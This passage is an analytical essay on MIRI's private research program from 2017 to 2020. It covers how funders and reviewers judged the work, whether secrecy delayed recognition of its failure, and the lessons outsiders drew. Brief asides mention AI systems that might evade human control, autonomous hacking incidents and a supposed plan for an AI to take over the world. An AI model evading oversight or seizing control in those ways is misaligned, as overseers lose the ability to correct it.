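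The comparison with overhead is imperfect because an office manager helps researchers write papers, whereas the private program competed with public research for money and talented people. MIRI would also have looked better by this method if it had closed the program on its first day. That was a serious defect in the method for donors who believed that the secret work might be MIRI's most valuable.

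### The fear of finding out too late

MIRI's defender did worry that secrecy could leave him unable to plan around the organization's research. If MIRI had said nothing about its progress in the 2019 fundraiser, he wrote, he would have had to act as though that large part of the organization did not exist, because planning around it for five years would have carried a serious risk of learning at the end that "we've increasingly realised this research is doomed". He relied heavily on MIRI's yearly reports and its few published results, and would have found it hard to lose them.

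His concern adds usefully to the debate about donations, because other people's plans depended on MIRI too. A researcher who thought MIRI had a good chance of finding new foundations for AI might reasonably have worked on something else, and a funder might have left that kind of research to MIRI. Both would have wanted to know as soon as MIRI's chances fell.

MIRI announced the failure about a year later, much sooner than in the defender's five-year example, and he had already had a mild warning. There is no good evidence that MIRI's leaders had privately considered the work doomed for years, since they were still planning to hire more researchers in early 2020. But the warning did not help outsiders plan much, because they learned from it only that progress was slow, and then learned from the next report that the main effort was over.

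### How the large funders decided

Large funders might have been able to learn more than Larks, because they employed specialists and MIRI had strong reasons to answer their questions. But the public explanations for their 2019 and 2020 grants contain very little about the research.

Open Philanthropy set the size of its grants to MIRI in those years using a committee that advised it on funding organizations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. It wrote that the committee's combined judgments had determined the amount of the 2019 grant, and that its own view of the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI had changed little. It did not say that any committee member had seen the private work.

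The Survival and Flourishing Fund used a more unusual procedure, asking several recommenders to state how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. A recommender might value MIRI's first $100,000 highly and its fifth $100,000 much less. The recommenders discussed and revised their figures, and the funders decided how much to rely on each recommender. A computer program then used these inputs to propose grants, which the funders could adjust. This is a sensible way to combine opinions, but it does not give anyone access to research that an applicant keeps private. The fund does not appear to have said whether any recommender had read MIRI's private research.

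Combining many judgments helps only with some kinds of mistake. If each person's error has a shared part c and an individual part e, the error of the average is

c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Adding people to a committee tends to cancel out their individual errors but does not reduce the errors they share. People who all rely on Soares's reports, Yudkowsky's reputation and the same few papers are likely to share many errors. One qualified reader of the private work could have been more useful than several more committee members without access to it.

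The funders were probably relying mostly on their opinion of MIRI's people and earlier work. Some may have learned about the research in confidence, since the AI safety field was small and many of the people in it knew each other. But if a funder had read the work and found it promising, MIRI would have had good reason to tell other donors, as Larks had publicly suggested in 2018.

These decisions also affected smaller donors. Open Philanthropy preferred to pay for only part of an organization's budget, about 60% in MIRI's case. Larks objected to this policy because it forced other donors to do their own research before making up the difference. Those donors could not do that research on MIRI's private program. They could take Open Philanthropy's grant as a sign of quality, but a committee had set the amount, apparently without seeing the work either.

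### "Haskell programmers"

Outsiders still knew very little in November 2021, almost a year after MIRI had announced the failure. A researcher commenting on the published conversation in which Yudkowsky described his pessimism about alignment angrily accused MIRI of contempt for experiments and of caring only about decision theory and logic. He later apologized for his tone and for stating his impressions as facts. Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that the accusation was exaggerated.

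Another outside researcher then told Bensinger that he was not imagining very well how MIRI looked from the outside. The researcher said the public could see a lot of work on logic and decision theory, an abandoned machine learning agenda whose researchers had left, and Yudkowsky's frequent statements that nearly everyone in machine learning was pursuing dead ends. The researcher also knew of a private agenda that "involved Haskell programmers", but added, "that's about all I know about it". For all the researcher knew, it resembled MIRI's earlier work on modal logic, the logic of statements about what is provable or necessary.

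The private program had been MIRI's main attempt to test its ideas with software. The critic believed that MIRI was uninterested in experiments, in part because MIRI had kept this work private. Bensinger knew about the program, so the accusation seemed plainly wrong to him, though it seemed like a fair summary to outsiders. After some discussion, the researcher who had mentioned Haskell suggested that the private work might explain why they had understood the word "experimental" so differently.

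In the same published conversation, Yudkowsky wished for a secret team of about five good machine learning researchers to try ideas that would probably fail. Larks was similarly puzzled by this request, and in his review that winter he asked whether that was not simply a description of MIRI.

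## Whether secrecy delayed the recognition of failure

MIRI pursued the private program for more than three and a half years before its leaders gave up on it as their main effort. They might have given up sooner if other researchers had been able to read the work. Secrecy may have made MIRI's leaders slower to see that the research was failing, the rest of the field slower to find out, and people and money slower to move elsewhere.

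### What the dates can measure

How late MIRI's leaders were in recognizing the failure depends on when the evidence first became good enough to convince a sensible person who had all of it. Only people who have seen the research could say when that was. The leaders were about two years late if it was in 2018, but hardly late at all if it was in the autumn of 2020. The length of the program does not settle this, because an ambitious project can reasonably take several years to fail.

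The field's wait for the news is easier to measure. In April 2020, MIRI was still telling supporters that it was in a good position to grow, and on December 21 it announced that the research had been disappointing. If its leaders meant what they wrote in April, they lost hope during those eight months, so the public heard no more than eight months late. However, MIRI did not explain why the research had disappointed it, and nearly six years later the public still does not know.

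MIRI took about two years to withdraw from the research. It began moving staff to other work around the time of the announcement but supported the research on a smaller scale through 2022. It is hard to say whether or when donors withdrew their support for the research, since they also supported MIRI for other reasons.

### How secrecy could have hidden the problem from MIRI

Writing for skeptics is a good way to find mistakes, even if none of them reply. An author who wants to persuade a stranger has to define the terms, explain what the method is supposed to achieve and answer the obvious objections, and may discover in the process that the idea doesn't work. In the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that writing the logical induction paper had left its authors less confused. Yet in the same post he listed freedom from "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences" among the advantages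 of keeping results private. MIRI's researchers could still write careful reports for each other, but colleagues who share an author's assumptions are less likely to question them.

MIRI chose its staff partly for their shared assumptions. By 2018 it had relaxed this standard slightly, but Soares still wanted people who were "fairly close on research taste". Shared taste helps a small group work quickly, but it also makes the group worse at noticing mistakes that come from that taste, because the people most likely to question the basic idea are those who never found it attractive. Most such people were outside MIRI, and the secrecy policy reduced their contact with the research, as MIRI had predicted.

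The researchers may also have heard too little from each other. If the rule against asking colleagues about their work lasted beyond 2017, a researcher whose project had stalled might not have known that others were stuck too. People who get stuck separately will probably each blame their own project, but if they compare notes, they are more likely to suspect the theory behind all the projects.

The best evidence that MIRI could have recognized the failure earlier comes from 2020, when it moved away from the program after many of its researchers began living and working together during the pandemic. If a few months of closer contact were enough to change their minds, much of the evidence may have been available for some time. But these researchers had improved their communication with each other while still working in private, so this episode is better evidence about MIRI's internal habits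 than about its lack of outside critics.

### Reasons to think it made little difference

MIRI recognized the failure in less than four years, which is not long for basic research. Soares had also told donors a year earlier that progress was slower than expected. A group that could no longer recognize bad news would probably not have lost confidence so gradually and openly.

Privacy may even have made the research easier to stop. Researchers who have published a theory often have reputations that depend on it, and their students may be building careers on it. MIRI had published no technical claims about the new directions, so it had nothing to retract. But it had still committed itself publicly in 2018, when its leaders said that none of them expected the research to die soon, and that optimism helped it recruit staff and raise money.

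People at MIRI also had a strong motive to look for signs of failure. They believed they were working to a deadline, so they would have considered each extra year on a failing project a serious loss. This motive could not replace good criticism, but it made complacency less likely.

### MIRI's record when it worked in the open

These arguments are hard to weigh without a comparison. The closest one is MIRI before 2017, when it published most of its research, and that period offers evidence for both sides.

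MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in May 2016 and cut it back during 2017. It took at most about a year and a half to lose confidence in this public line of research, less than half the time it needed for the private program. But MIRI had done very little work on the agenda, which made it much easier to drop, and the people working on it left.

Agent foundations is the opposite case. MIRI made this research its main focus in 2013 and kept a team on it until 2024, even though outside experts examined it closely in 2016 and most were unimpressed. Those who value the research would not call this a delay, but it shows that MIRI could continue for years despite informed, public criticism.

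### The 2016 review

The funder Open Philanthropy arranged that examination to help decide how much money to give MIRI. It asked for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might contribute. All five were in agent foundations. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses, and the fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

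Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results that existed as papers or drafts. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for risks from advanced AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare impressions.

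The remaining result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who both reviewed it. MIRI had therefore already tried getting outside criticism of confidential work two years before it announced its nondisclosure policy. It could have shown the private program to one or two trusted outsiders in the same way, and perhaps it did, but it does not appear to have said so.

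The reviewers generally thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Most advisers also did not think solving the agent foundations problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years.

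Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it could support. It gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar did better than the rest. They had worked out how a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, could reason about a system like itself. The external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this. The paper is also the public work most closely related to the private program, since Fallenstein's ideas helped start the program and both combined formal theory with software.

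The same reviewer noticed that the method had not been tried on any realistic example of a self-modifying program, and that the proof checker needed for such an example seemed not to have been built. The reviewer warned that the approach might fail at a larger scale in ways that were "hard to predict today". Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with this assessment and added that the follow-up project was going slowly because the theorem prover needed more development.

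Slow software development later became one of MIRI's complaints about the private program. The reviewer was discussing a different project and did not foresee this, but the comment is an example of what MIRI gave up. An expert who did not share MIRI's theoretical outlook found a practical weakness just by reading a paper.

Other comments were less useful. One of the advisers suggested that an AI system might avoid the logical obstacles to trusting its own reasoning if it were modular and improved only certain parts. Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it did not help. Outsiders often suggest ideas that insiders have already ruled out, especially if the insiders have not published their failures.

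### Dewey's estimate of 10%

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) explained in more detail his doubts about MIRI's attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in the design of an advanced AI system would be catastrophic.

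But he had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. He also thought that really promising basic research would have attracted more support from AI researchers. He gave the work about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and they had little other alignment research to rely on. He lowered this to about 10% when he allowed for the other research they would probably have.

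He found it most promising to instead train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If that worked, he thought MIRI's theories would add little.

Dewey did not recommend that MIRI stop. A 10% chance of being very helpful is a good reason to support some research on a problem this important, particularly if few others will fund it. He thought MIRI was then about the right size to find out whether he was mistaken. But its spending more than tripled over the next three years, mostly to fund research he had not assessed.

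He also recognized that his argument had a weakness, because a lack of supporters is not always a sign of poor work. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, said he suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's partly because fewer people had criticized it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their objections.

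This is evidence against the idea that publication reliably produces criticism, since Christiano's approach was public and prominent. Dai's point also suggests a danger of working in private. In 2018 Soares found the new directions more exciting in some ways than agent foundations, which outsiders had been criticizing for years. The new directions were more recent and almost nobody outside MIRI had seen them, so part of their appeal may have come from a lack of criticism.

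Dai also pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a machine learning background or favored approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another participant replied that Christiano had first worked on MIRI's approach and probably knew it better than anyone else outside the organization. Christiano was also one of the more optimistic advisers, and his criticism was milder than that of most of the others.

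Some people still think the critics were wrong. In *What Just Happened* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that Dewey and his colleagues deferred to the research taste of people who did not yet take the danger of AGI seriously, and that MIRI deserved much more money. Ngo now works on agent foundations and acknowledges that his argument could look self-interested. He also accepts that events have vindicated the expectation that existing methods could lead close to AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. That makes the advisers' warning about deep learning look stronger, because they were most pessimistic about MIRI's research in roughly the situation that came about.

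### Whether the critics changed MIRI's course

Soares answered both assessments politely and in detail, but neither seems to have changed MIRI's direction. MIRI (2016) announced the grant in September 2016 and wrote that the money would help it continue its planned growth and double the research team again. MIRI did change its strategy the following spring, but attributed the change to a belief that AGI might come sooner.

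The change also took MIRI further from what its critics had hoped for. Open Philanthropy had thought MIRI's research might improve because some of the staff were turning to machine learning, but MIRI cut back its machine learning agenda. Soares himself said the private program was unlikely to appeal to people who weren't excited by research like logical induction, a group that presumably included most of the 2016 reviewers.

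MIRI's critics wanted different things, so satisfying them would not have been easy. The donor Larks wrote in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) that he had considered MIRI's announced turn toward machine learning a mistake. He was relieved to find that most of its published work was still agent foundations research, which he thought few people elsewhere would do.

The new program involved building software to test ideas, but MIRI did not describe this as a response to reviewers who wanted realistic examples.

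One reason for the lack of influence is that MIRI had expected the criticism. Before the 2016 review, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions. For one of the papers on logical uncertainty, he gave a 60% chance that an external reviewer would find it "meh", with 20% each for good and bad. These predictions were fairly accurate, although he gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper only a 10% chance of a good reception. MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, then

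P(lukewarm review if MIRI is making progress) ≈ P(lukewarm review if it is not)

and a lukewarm review gives MIRI almost no reason to change its mind.

Yudkowsky went further in an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the review. He expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, and thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may have been right, since many good ideas look obvious afterwards. But this belief gives anyone who holds it a reason to discount nearly every outside reviewer, including those who are correct.

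Soares did say he would be surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the paper, and still concluded that it had no bearing on the problem. He also hoped that outsiders would find it easier to judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions as it built a record of solving problems or failing to solve them. This was a sensible way to judge them, and the private program should have been an important part of that record. Because MIRI kept the details private, outsiders can count the program as a failure but can't tell which intuitions were wrong.

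Outside praise had a clearer effect than outside criticism. Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that the views of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it skeptical overall. But the new grant gave MIRI two and a half times as much per year as before, just as MIRI was starting the private program. If MIRI had published its early work on the program, one enthusiastic reader might have helped to prolong the program.

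### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much outside critics could have helped. Suppose a research program has already failed, in the sense that someone could notice the evidence. If the people inside have the same probability, p = 0.3, of noticing by themselves each year, they will take an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, years.

Now suppose that outsiders can see the work and have a probability q = 0.4 of noticing in any year. This helps only if the insiders listen. If they heed a correct warning with probability h, the chance that outsiders change their minds in a given year is qh. The insiders remain mistaken for another year only if they fail to notice by themselves and also receive no warning that they heed. The probability of this is (1 − p)(1 − qh), so

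average wait = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − qh))

| How often insiders heed a correct warning | Chance of recognizing the failure each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or outsiders cannot see the work | 30% | 3.3 years |
| One time in ten | 33% | 3.0 years |
| Eight times in ten | 52% | 1.9 years |

An organization gains about 17 months from showing its work to outsiders if it usually listens to them, but only about three and a half months if it rarely does. The critics are equally perceptive in both cases, so the value of openness depends heavily on whether the organization listens.

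Judging by MIRI's response to the assessments of 2016 and 2017, the chance that it would listen to criticism of its overall direction was nearer to one in ten. That is a guess from two episodes, and nobody knows whether those warnings were correct. Soares was more receptive to narrower technical comments, and MIRI might have listened more to a critic it had chosen itself.

The model leaves out the time it takes to write papers and answer critics. If this work distracted insiders enough to lower their own chance of noticing from 30% to below about 27%, an organization that listened to critics one time in ten would recognize failure later in the open than in private. But writing for skeptics could also help insiders notice mistakes and raise their chance above 30%.

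It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a program is going well, but each year there is a 20% chance that critics wrongly pronounce it hopeless. An organization that heeds such warnings 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of abandoning the program within four years, compared with about 8% if it heeds them 10% of the time. MIRI had been hearing for years that its research was unpromising, so it had some reason to resist such criticism.

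Two further assumptions in the model probably overstate how useful critics are. The first is that insiders and outsiders notice failure independently. A decisive failed experiment would be obvious to both groups at about the same time, and an ambiguous one might convince neither. The second is that outsiders are paying attention, but a good review of MIRI's earlier work had taken a dozen experts and about 100 hours of Dewey's time.

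### How strong the evidence is for each delay

Secrecy probably delayed recognition of the failure inside MIRI somewhat, but the evidence is weak. MIRI missed some useful criticism, and the events of 2020 suggest that its researchers could have reached their conclusion earlier. However, they reached it by communicating better among themselves, and MIRI had not changed direction when outsiders criticized its public work. If MIRI had published everything and otherwise behaved the same way, it seems more likely to have recognized the failure a few months earlier than two years earlier. Showing the research in confidence to a critic it respected might have helped more.

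The evidence about when the field learned of the failure is better. MIRI's 2020 statements indicate a delay of at most eight months, and anyone who read its 2019 fundraiser had some warning. Secrecy did little to delay news of the failure, but it did much more to keep the field from learning the reason. Soares himself was unsure of the reason in December 2020, so MIRI may not have fully known it either.

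There is moderately good evidence that secrecy weakened an outside check on MIRI, and weaker evidence that it helped MIRI keep its funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth two years later, and said it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case before renewing its support again. By late 2018 most of MIRI's new research was private. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published such a reassessment, and it made larger grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020 than in 2016. The evidence about funding is weaker because Open Philanthropy had already increased its support in 2017 while remaining skeptical of research it could read.

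Secrecy seems to have had the opposite effect on smaller donors, some of whom moved their money before anyone announced a failure. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* discussed donors' concerns, including a lack of data for comparing MIRI with other charities. Larks had already stopped giving for that reason.

There is little evidence beyond the hiring dates of how secrecy affected the people MIRI hired during the program. A new researcher was due to start as late as February 2020, ten months before the announcement. Some of these hires might have chosen other work if they could have read the research before joining, but none appears to have said so publicly.

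## What others concluded from the episode

People outside MIRI have drawn very different lessons from the private program's failure. They had little information, because MIRI did not describe the research when it announced in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that its leaders had lost hope in it. Many were discussing MIRI's whole history, so their arguments only partly apply to this program.

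| Interpretation | What someone would need to know to confirm it |
|---|---|
| Secrecy cost the field useful negative results | What the researchers tried and why it failed |
| The program was a good bet that lost | How likely success was, judging by the evidence in 2017 |
| The failure shows that alignment is very hard | Whether a better team or theory would have failed too |
| MIRI started from a mistaken premise | Whether the theory was wrong or the work was only slow |
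| MIRI was too insular | Which mistakes outsiders would have caught |

### The missing negative results

In a 2022 forum post, a writer hoping to work on alignment called MIRI a "central point of failure for learning and secrecy". The writer complained that in some areas of research, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, what had failed or how. Yudkowsky had pointed to some papers he considered failures, on how to make an AI system accept correction, but the writer knew of no detailed post-mortem of MIRI's approaches. MIRI's staff had described their mistakes in strategy, which the writer found less useful.

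A SAT solver, a program for solving logical puzzles, illustrates why the reason for a failure is valuable. The solver tries to make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Suppose it sets A, B, C and D to true and reaches a contradiction. If it learns only that this combination failed, it can rule out one of the 16 possible combinations. If it works out that A and C caused the contradiction, it can rule out four:

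not (A and B and C and D): excludes 1 of 16

not (A and C): excludes 4 of 16

Outsiders know that one combination of theory, staff, tools and schedule failed at MIRI. This is of little use to them because they were never likely to repeat that exact combination.

The writer expected other researchers either to repeat MIRI's mistakes or to trust its judgment blindly. The writer also suspected that people were afraid to suggest strange ideas because they imagined MIRI had already tried them and kept the failure secret. This could do more harm than duplicated work, because researchers can't check how a new idea differs from a failed attempt they only suspect happened. The post gave no example of anyone who had dropped an idea for this reason, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

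The writer accepted that some ideas should stay secret. They suggested either a large closed-door conference each year or a MIRI that ran several small teams with different approaches and was "open on the inside, closed to the outside". If Jessica Taylor's account of the ban on asking colleagues about their projects is right, MIRI was not fully open internally in 2017.

In a later online discussion, one participant gave another reason for public post-mortems, which was that people who expect to explain a failure will make more sensible choices from the start. However, the participant thought it was more natural to ask for a post-mortem from the Center for Applied Rationality, which had run workshops with MIRI, because MIRI had worked against a deadline that others imposed. Such a deadline can explain why MIRI stopped without showing whether the theory was sound.

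### Could the details still be dangerous?

Ideas that didn't work for the people who had them can still be useful to others. But a commenter playing devil's advocate argued that alignment might be so entangled with capabilities that sharing even alignment research would speed up AI development.

In the discussion of the first post of *What Just Happened*, Richard Ngo's 2026 series on the history of alignment, a reader offered a historical example. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, one can give each outcome x a number u(x), so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher

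expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the outcomes. They were writing about economics and games. But reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems to maximize expected reward, relies on a very similar idea, and the reader thought the theorem had plausibly sped it up. This is much like Soares's example of probability theory, and it is a fair reason for caution about deep ideas that succeed.

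If the private program failed only because the work was slow, and its theory was right, a richer organization might be able to finish it. Rob Bensinger wrote in 2022 that the research directions might still offer a "tiny scrap of hope", which was MIRI's standard for making sure an idea got funding. But nobody outside MIRI had seen the research, so they could not ask for money to continue it.

The danger was probably small. By the time MIRI gave up, AI developers had a method that worked and were investing heavily in it. They had little reason to switch to an unfinished alternative. Its inventors had struggled with it for more than three years, and Soares had never expected it to be as fast or convenient.

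Ideas for improving the systems that developers already use seem riskier. In the second post of *What Just Happened*, Ngo mentions chain-of-thought prompting, which has a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. He understands that a researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream, but did not publicize it widely for fear of speeding up AI. A member of the research group ACS replied that his group had discussed similar ideas in early 2023 and had not written them up. Other people developed such techniques anyway, so keeping an idea close to current practice secret may delay its development only briefly. Ideas far from current practice are less likely to be dangerous.

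MIRI has a moderately good case for keeping its methods private, but a poor one for withholding the reason they failed. It could say whether its software was ever ready for a decisive test without publishing any algorithms. A more convincing reason for not explaining the failure is that a careful post-mortem would take time from people who have moved on to other work.

Ngo regards the nondisclosure policy as a sign of integrity, because MIRI was willing to give up some prestige out of concern about capabilities. This is a reasonable judgment of MIRI's motives even if the ideas were harmless, but it is not evidence that the secrecy did any good. MIRI may also have sacrificed less than it seems. It lost some donors through secrecy, but the contributions it received peaked in 2021. By contrast, the member of ACS complained that groups get almost no credit for holding back, and said his own group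 had trouble keeping staff and finding funding.

### A good bet that lost

A MIRI employee's view that the research had been the right bet has some support outside the organization. In the comments on *What Just Happened*, Ngo wrote that MIRI had "the kind of plan that failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve agent foundations, rather than putting a lot of money and computing power into systems that nobody understood. Another participant argued that MIRI's attempt had not made the world's situation significantly worse, and asked whether anyone would really have preferred that no competent, funded group try.

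This defense fits what outsiders can see. The private program probably cost no more than about $15 million and did no known harm. But it stopped early, and that doesn't show that a later failure would have been as harmless. If MIRI had found a powerful replacement for gradient descent and then discovered that it was no easier to align, the failure would have been much more dangerous, and MIRI would have had to rely on secrecy to contain it.

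Wei Dai gave MIRI as an example of how bad people are at strategy, because it had planned for years to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's stated plan from around 2013 and the lack of a clear retraction until much later. He also recalled hearing from Taylor, sometime after 2016, that MIRI wanted to hire people for a major effort to reach AGI.

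Taylor may have been describing the start of the private program. If she was right, the program was much more ambitious than its public description, because MIRI would have had to find new foundations, build AGI on them and finish before far larger competitors. But this is Dai's recollection of a conversation years earlier with Taylor, who saw only the program's first months. Ngo thought Dai was probably overstating how far MIRI meant to build such a system itself. In his second post, Ngo wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had tried to build AGI based on agent foundations, but he referred readers to Dai's comment for details, so his statement is not independent evidence.

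Dai had already had a similar argument in 2025. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he first wrote that MIRI's plan was to build a friendly AI "to take over the world", then changed the wording after a discussion with Taylor and one other person. Taylor also found an old passage saying that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating such an AI. A critic accepted that MIRI had discussed building extremely powerful systems, but saw little evidence that MIRI itself had planned to build one and take over the world.

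Soares's public statements fit a modest plan to help AI developers better than a plan to overtake them, since he wrote in 2018 that MIRI's findings would have to reach the people building AI. A small group could sensibly bet on finding something useful to those developers, but a bet on overtaking the whole industry is much harder to defend.

### Does the failure show that alignment is hard?

The comments on Alex Turner's *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater* (2025) contain two opposite interpretations of the episode. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had commented on MIRI's secrecy as a student in 2018, under the name TurnTrout. In the talk, he put the chance of human extinction from AGI at 10% or more. He worried partly because companies were racing and authoritarian governments might misuse AI. But he did not think it was hard, "as a question of computer science",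 to get an AI to prioritize the intended goals.

A commenter was shocked, because MIRI had worked on that problem for two decades and failed to solve it. Someone replied that MIRI had failed partly because it was "wrong and philosophically confused", and that its incorrect assumptions made failure unsurprising. Someone also argued, leaving MIRI's record aside, that existing methods might stop working once AI systems could evade human control or did things very different from what they were trained on.

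The private program's failure gives little support to either side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be very hard or manageable. An ambitious search for new foundations might have a 99% chance of failing if alignment is very hard, and an 80% chance if it is manageable, since most such searches fail. Then

new odds that alignment is very hard = 1 × 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24

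and the probability rises from 50% to only about 55%.

A good post-mortem could change the estimate much more. If it described an obstacle that any approach would have to overcome, and such a finding was six times as likely if alignment is very hard as if it is not, the probability that alignment is very hard would rise to about 86%. If it showed only that the programmers never finished their software, the probability might barely change. MIRI has not released the information people would need to learn about alignment from its failure.

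The two decades as a whole are somewhat better evidence, because they include several lines of research that outsiders could read, but few people worked on them. Someone in the discussion of *What Just Happened* pointed out that only MIRI and various academics had come close to trying to find physics-like theories of intelligence, and that this was very little compared with the effort put into deep learning. MIRI's conclusion that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time depends on its view of the whole field, not just on this program.

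Outsiders also could not have known enough about the private program to support the claim that MIRI was philosophically confused. Even Soares, who had seen more of the work, could not tell whether the theory was flawed.

### The premise about neural networks

The most specific criticism of MIRI came from a commenter who had worked on and off near machine learning since the 1990s. The commenter compared MIRI's papers from the 2010s to Cyc, a long-running project to build AI from hand-written facts and logical rules, and thought both had wrongly assumed that the inner workings of intelligence could be mostly legible.

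The commenter explained this with naive Bayes, a simple method for filtering spam. The filter looks at the words w₁ to wₙ in a message and calculates

odds of spam = prior odds × [P(w₁ | spam) / P(w₁ | not spam)] × … × [P(wₙ | spam) / P(wₙ | not spam)]

If "lottery" is 20 times as common in spam as in other mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by 20. Anyone can look up how much each word contributed to the result. This works because individual words carry meaning. A single dot in a photograph of an apple means almost nothing, so a program that recognizes apples has to combine thousands of numbers in ways that are very hard to follow. The commenter said that researchers who worked with images or sound had learned this decades ago, while those who worked with language or toy planning problems could avoid it for longer.

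Another participant answered that Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc and similar projects for many years, so MIRI's approach might be mistaken but did not repeat their mistake. The commenter partly accepted this and deferred to people who had read the papers in detail. Someone else imagined a future in which trained networks never become safe, and a scholar near the end of humanity concludes that the old rule-based approach had at least been compatible with provable safety, even though other methods produced powerful AI first.

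These comments were about MIRI's published work. They are relevant to the private program because MIRI wanted parts of cognition to be "very transparent as cognition", which is roughly what the commenter thought was impossible. But Soares had explicitly rejected a return to hand-written rules, and nobody outside MIRI knows what he intended to use instead.

Reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book revived the dispute. Clara Collier wrote in *Asterisk* magazine that modern AI was completely different from the technology Yudkowsky had imagined in 2008, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She thought some of the differences might count against MIRI's argument, since today's most capable systems learn from human writing that expresses human values.

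A reader who quoted her review added that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still favored symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols and rules. Someone replied with a passage from 2008 in which Yudkowsky said that systems usually called "good old-fashioned AI" would not produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. In January 2026, the reader noted that he had misremembered important details, so his claim is poor evidence.

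A MIRI employee answered that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux" for MIRI. He said the important factors were how powerful a system was and how precisely people could determine its real goals. He thought deep learning made things worse because developers now grew systems they did not understand. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program but still knows it will win. A critic replied that a claim as specific as human extinction had to depend on the details of how actual AI works.

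The employee's answer may be a good defense of MIRI's warnings, but it is a much weaker defense of the private program, which depended heavily on how people would build AI. Someone can believe that any superhuman AI would be dangerous and still think it was a mistake to spend years on a replacement for the method everyone else was using. The success of gradient descent also does not refute MIRI's objections that trained networks are opaque and may pursue the wrong goals. When a reader of *What Just Happened* wrote that technical safety research had become surprisingly good, Ngo called this "pretty bizarre" after the autonomous hacking incidents of 2026. The reader agreed that the incidents revealed a real problem.

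Part of the disagreement was about what limits progress in AI. In 2021, Bensinger wrote that MIRI thought AGI was held back mostly by missing insights rather than by hardware. If so, a small group with the right ideas might have found a competitive alternative. An outside researcher disagreed, saying that insights depend on hardware because they come more easily to people who can try many things. Existing methods have progressed since then, as Ngo acknowledges, which favors the outside researcher's view.

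Ngo thinks MIRI and Paul Christiano both made a subtler mistake. In his account, they saw an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch, and overlooked that it could also be used to align neural networks that other people had built in the ordinary way. Ngo now works on agent foundations because of that possibility.

Ngo is a little unfair to MIRI, because Soares had allowed in 2018 for applying its ideas to deep-learning systems if AGI was near. Still, MIRI put its main effort into the replacement. It is also uncertain whether Ngo's alternative would have worked better. A longtime contributor to agent foundations replied that he loved the field but saw little connection between it and aligning the AI systems people were developing.

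### Insularity

Some people see MIRI's troubles as part of a wider habit in AI safety of working mostly with friends and allies. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 Transformer article, argues that researchers built their own system of training, funding and publication because universities were too slow. It argues that a small, close community therefore directs much of the field, and that its ideas do not get enough scrutiny. The article mentions MIRI as the origin of modern alignment research but does not discuss the private program.

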